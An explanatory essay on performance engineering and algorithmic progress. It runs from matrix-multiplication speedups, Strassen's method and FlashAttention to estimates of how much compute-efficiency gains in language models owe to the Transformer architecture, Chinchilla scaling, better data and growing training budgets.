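In his lecture, Leiserson describes a series of improvements to the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an 18-core machine. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) gives the timings for the last steps.

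| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous row | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | Language |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | Memory use |
| Compiler optimization | 55 | 3.3 | Compiler |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | Parallelism |
| Parallel recursion | 1.30 | 2.3 | Memory use |
| Vector instructions | 0.39 | 3.3 | Vector units |

Language and compiler together account for a factor of about 59, parallelism for 18, better use of memory for 15 and vector instructions for 3.3. The 2020 paper's version of the exercise reached a similar total speedup, which Mytton gives as a factor of 62,806, including a factor of 47 from moving to C. The split depends on the machine and on the quality of the code in each version.

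Every version performs the same 137 billion arithmetic operations, so they all have the same running time in the random-access model. This is a strong argument for better machine models, but a model that included caches and cores would still not account for the largest speedup factor, which comes from the language and compiler.

Schardl also ran the recursive program on a newer machine with 48 cores and about 5.5 times the peak speed. It took 1.09 seconds, hardly less than before. The program got most of the benefit of the new hardware only after he reorganized the innermost calculation around the chip's vector registers, which cut the time to 0.052 seconds, a 21-fold speedup.

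### Less arithmetic or less data movement

The 0.39-second version ran at about 42 percent of its machine's peak speed. Further tuning could make it at most 2.4 times faster unless it also reduced the amount of arithmetic.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices by splitting each into quarters and doing seven half-size multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applied repeatedly, this lowers the running time for n-by-n matrices from n³ to about n^2.81. For n = 4,096, splitting all the way down to single numbers would cut the number of multiplications to about a fifth.

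Programmers usually apply Strassen's method for only one or two levels of recursion, because each level adds 18 additions and subtractions of half-size matrices. At the first level, these extra operations amount to less than 1 percent of the operations saved, but matrix addition does very little arithmetic for each number fetched, so its speed depends on the memory. Benson and Ballard (2014), in *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication*, tested Strassen's method and newer related methods. Some beat Intel's standard library by more than 15 percent in parallel, though limited memory bandwidth kept them from making full use of additional cores. *FalconGEMM* (2026) describes lower-complexity multiplication that exceeds the hardware's peak speed, which is possible because programmers conventionally calculate speed as if a program had done all the arithmetic of the standard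 method. At sizes like 4,096, the saving from lower-complexity methods is still small next to the 15-fold gain from better memory use.

Moving data takes a lot of energy as well as time. Writing a 16-bit number to off-chip memory and reading it back can take as much energy as 4,000 multiplications and additions on the chip. It can therefore be more efficient to calculate a result twice than to store it.

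FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, speeds up attention, the operation in which a language model compares every word of a text with every other word, by moving less data. For n words, attention produces a table of n² scores, which the standard method writes to the graphics processor's main memory and then reads back. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough for on-chip memory. Turning scores into weights requires the total of each row, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects earlier results as new blocks come in. During training, it recalculates scores instead of storing them. The result is the same as the standard method's, apart from rounding. In one of the 2022 tests, FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than the standard method but moved about a ninth as much data, and it ran nearly six times as fast.

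A later version, FlashAttention-4, deals with a different bottleneck. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply matrices about twice as fast as the previous generation, but their special units for exponentials, which attention also needs, are no faster, so FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials on the general arithmetic units. FlashAttention has needed substantial redesign for new chips, unlike a cache-oblivious algorithm, which is meant to work on any machine with caches.

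### The hardware lottery

Fitting algorithms to existing chips may steer research toward ideas that suit those chips. Sara Hooker made this objection in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", which argues that research ideas often succeed because they fit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the central methods decades before graphics processors, built for video games, made large networks practical. An equally good idea that runs badly on graphics processors might be going unnoticed today.

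In his lecture, Schardl compared two ways of multiplying blocks on the same chip. One needed only half as many loads from the fastest cache, because it rearranged numbers that were already in the vector registers. But it was slower, taking 0.063 seconds while the other took 0.052. Only one unit on that chip could do the rearranging, and the program also needed that unit for arithmetic. Later Intel chips can do some of the rearranging on a second unit, so the method with fewer loads might be faster there.

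One reply is to design hardware and algorithms together. In MIT CSAIL's account of the 2020 paper, Leiserson says that computer scientists should learn how to make software, algorithms and hardware work together "instead of putting them in different silos". Schardl adds that hardware for a particular domain can make applications tens to hundreds of times faster. Joint design answers only part of Hooker's objection, because a company will pay for a specialized chip only if it expects enough demand, so popular algorithms get their own hardware and become harder to displace. Machine models reduce this problem somewhat, since an algorithm designed for caches in general depends less on the details of one product.

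### Algorithms within software performance engineering

The 2020 paper listed algorithms separately from software, but Leiserson has since placed them inside a broader subject. The abstract of his March 2025 keynote at PPoPP, a parallel programming conference, lists algorithms as one technique of software performance engineering, along with caching, vectorization, loop unrolling and several others (*Setting a Course for Post-Moore Software Performance*). The matrix example makes this grouping reasonable, because recursive multiplication is a different algorithm from the simple loops, but its advantage comes entirely from how it uses the machine.

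Skill in algorithms and skill in programming do not always go together. At the 2025 seminar, Hannah Bast discussed databases that follow the same standard but differ in speed by many orders of magnitude. She joked that academics write poor code, that open-source programmers "slept in their algorithms class", and that firms give up on research after a while.

Leiserson also wrote a paper with William Gropp, Randal Burns, Brian LaMacchia and Michela Taufer for the Computing Research Association, under the same title as the keynote. They call for US investment in research, education and training. Hazenbush (2025) reports in *CRA Launches 2024-2025 Quadrennial Paper Series as New Administration Takes Office* that they also warn that few software engineers have the necessary skills. The shortage matters because, unlike the gains from smaller transistors, these gains do not spread automatically.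 In MIT CSAIL's *MIT white paper recommends U.S. focus on software performance engineering*, Leiserson says that faster shared libraries can help, but high performance usually requires custom work on each application. He adds that without such work, the government's CHIPS Act spending on chipmaking could produce fast hardware that nobody can program effectively.

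## Efficiency gains in machine learning

Leiserson and his co-authors expected some of the largest gains from algorithms to come in new problem domains, and their 2020 paper gives machine learning as an example. Progress in machine learning is harder to measure than in sorting or maximum flow. A sorting program must put the list in order, and a theorist can count the steps it needs, whereas a program that recognizes photographs is right only some of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that researchers generally cannot say how many training steps such a program needs to reach a given score.

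A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. To compare two training methods, researchers pick a target score and measure how much compute each method needs to reach it.

The compute-equivalent gain is the compute an old method needs to reach some score divided by the compute a new method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is fourfold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. For some changes f is the same at every scale,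 while for others it grows with C, just as the advantage of an n log n algorithm over an n² algorithm grows with n.

In machine learning, "algorithm" has a broader meaning that includes the architecture (how the network's calculations are arranged), the training method, and how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training examples. Some researchers also count better training data, which can greatly change the estimated efficiency gain.

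### Estimates from the historical record

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reimplemented 15 popular image-recognition models. They measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, on a standard collection of labeled photographs called ImageNet. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold for Moore's law.

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the pace of efficiency gains depends on the score they chose as the threshold. An early network can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, so later methods seem to save little. If the score is hard, the early network may not reach it with any amount of compute, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all of the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a different threshold could change the estimate by around a factor of ten.

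Erdil and Besiroglu collected the published accuracy of more than 100 image-recognition models and fitted a formula that relates accuracy to compute, data and year, so they did not have to choose a threshold. They found that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 25 months. At 25 months, the reduction is 1.4-fold a year, no faster than Moore's law.

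They also credited algorithms with about 71 percent of the gain in accuracy from AlexNet to a later network, ResNeXt-101, but with only about 25 percent of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. The lower share could be a sign of diminishing returns, or developers may have begun to spend much more on compute.

The usual reference for language models is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They analyzed hundreds of models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute grew about ten million-fold over the same period.

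Whitfill argued in 2025 that this figure may be about ten times too high. In historical data, models trained with more compute also tend to use it more efficiently, so it is easy in a statistical analysis to attribute the effect of one factor to the other. A tenfold correction spread over eleven years would lower the annual rate only from 2.5-fold to about 2-fold.

More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, combines many tests into a single scale of capability. Models quickly reach top marks on any one test, but the combined scale allows old and new models to be compared even if they were never given the same test. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Test scores reflect the finished model, including any training after the main phase,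 so this figure covers more kinds of improvement than the 2024 one.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the least compute any developer needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any efficient model that later matched them would look like a great advance in algorithms. The objection is sound if the question is how fast the best methods improve, but the higher figure is more relevant to how soon a smaller developer can match today's leading model.

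### Taking a Transformer apart

All these estimates infer the effect of algorithms from models that differ in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained their own models and changed one thing at a time. Neil Thompson co-authored both this study and the 22,000-fold estimate, so he was helping to test his own earlier result.

The experiments used the Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one modern component with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 200, so these are weak models.

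| Component | What it does | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Transforms the output of each unit | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments as training goes on | less than 1.05 |

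Researchers usually assume that efficiency gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues compared the full modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

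They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts were built for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, an old component performs worse in a new network than in the network it came from.

Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, the total stayed far below 22,000. Published estimates suggest a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied by 7.9, these give about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

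### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. Some of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable, and they set this floor at 1.9. The rest followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each architecture. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times more compute, the Transformer's avoidable loss falls by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its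 advantage by about 2.4.

Most of the other changes had little effect on the exponent. A Transformer with four components reverted to early versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and changing the optimizer also made little difference.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. With ten times as much compute, a developer would make the network about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2-fold each for the same increase in compute. This recommendation is known as Chinchilla scaling. Following the older advice wastes little compute at the model sizes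 that Kaplan's group tested, but more at much larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas and did not test it experimentally. They also do not know how many developers followed the older advice.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
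| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is calculated using logarithms. The two largest gains, 352-fold and 3.7-fold, have base-10 logarithms of 2.55 and 0.57, which add up to 3.12. The logarithm of the total gain, 3,360-fold, is 3.53, so these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress in this reconstruction.

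The total equals a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large, but the figure left after Whitfill's correction is close to the total. This agreement is encouraging because one figure comes from experiments and the other from a criticism of the statistics, but the experimental figure is very uncertain.

The largest experiments used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves extend about 100,000 times beyond the data. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning to train large Transformers well and published very little on scaling up LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The finding that a few changes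 dominate is more secure, because it held in all these sensitivity tests.

### The choice of baseline

When an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm it is compared with. Suppose a company adopts mixture-of-experts Transformers, then trains a larger model every year without changing its methods again. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but there is no progress compared with an ordinary Transformer, because that gain stays at about twofold.

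Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the smooth rise in measured efficiency may owe more to this steady growth than to a steady supply of ideas.

Comparing each model with the previous year's methods avoids most of the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the gain is about 3.3-fold. Some of that gain may come from the increase in compute, which the company can exclude by training a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

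Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure progress over intervals this short. If so, growing budgets inflate their figures only slightly. The historical estimates go back to 2012, so growing budgets could inflate them more.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may be a serious omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold.

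The earliest collection contained about nine billion pieces of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 researchers were collecting text from the whole web and filtering it with programs trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Whether this is progress in algorithms depends partly on the definition, because the filter is an algorithm but much of the gain comes from having more and better text.

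The comparison starts in 2019, two years after the Transformer appeared, so it leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. A modest gain from models after that date fits their result. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, because poor text does them less harm. They also doubt that model research contributed mainly by cutting compute. As networks and clusters of processors grew, training tended to become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research went into making larger runs possible.

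### Kaplan's view from inside a laboratory

Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 advice was replaced by Chinchilla scaling, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable anywhere. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that this count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A commenter replied that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

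Kaplan's claim conflicts less than it seems to with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that much of the measured progress depended on growing compute. Their experiments cover methods up to 2023 and measure only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan is describing finished models from a later period.

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure misses such gains. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,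 was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This alone does not show how much algorithms contributed, because more compute or better data would also lower the loss. According to Radar Digital, measured capabilities did not accelerate as much.

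Some disagreement would remain even if both sides studied the same models. When a new method works better with more compute, part of the improvement depends on both, and no experiment can divide that part between them. Kaplan does not treat methods and compute as alternatives, and he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Still, his figures make it hard to argue that every recent advance required a record-sized training run.

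### How this compares with the 2020 predictions

The prediction of large gains in new domains has held up well. Even the lower estimates for language models, about a doubling each year, are well above Moore's law and far above the 15 percent a year of the median textbook algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey, for problems with a million items. The first rate measures the compute needed to reach a given score and the second measures the steps needed to reach an exact answer, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain it.

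The word "sporadic" also fits. If one change of architecture produced 72 percent of a decade's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, then that progress was closer to a single jump followed by years of refinement than to the smooth curves in the historical estimates. The next jump may be hard to predict. A method that helps only at large scale can look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it replaces, so researchers without large budgets might discard it.

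The role of hardware complicates the 2020 argument. Leiserson and colleagues looked to the Top for gains because the Bottom was running out, but in language models the largest gain from the Top grew because developers kept using more compute. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. If compute stops growing, this source of gains could slow down too. Reinforcement learning and better data may depend less on growing compute, although experiments so far do not show how their benefits change at the largest scales.

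The 352-fold gain is measured by counting operations, so it also excludes gains from using the hardware better. FlashAttention saves time but does slightly more arithmetic, so by this measure it counts as a small loss. The count also excludes the Transformer's advantage in parallelism. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a 1,000-word text has a span of at least 1,000 dependent steps. During training, a Transformer can process all the words at the same time, so its span is far shorter and it can keep thousands of processing units busy.
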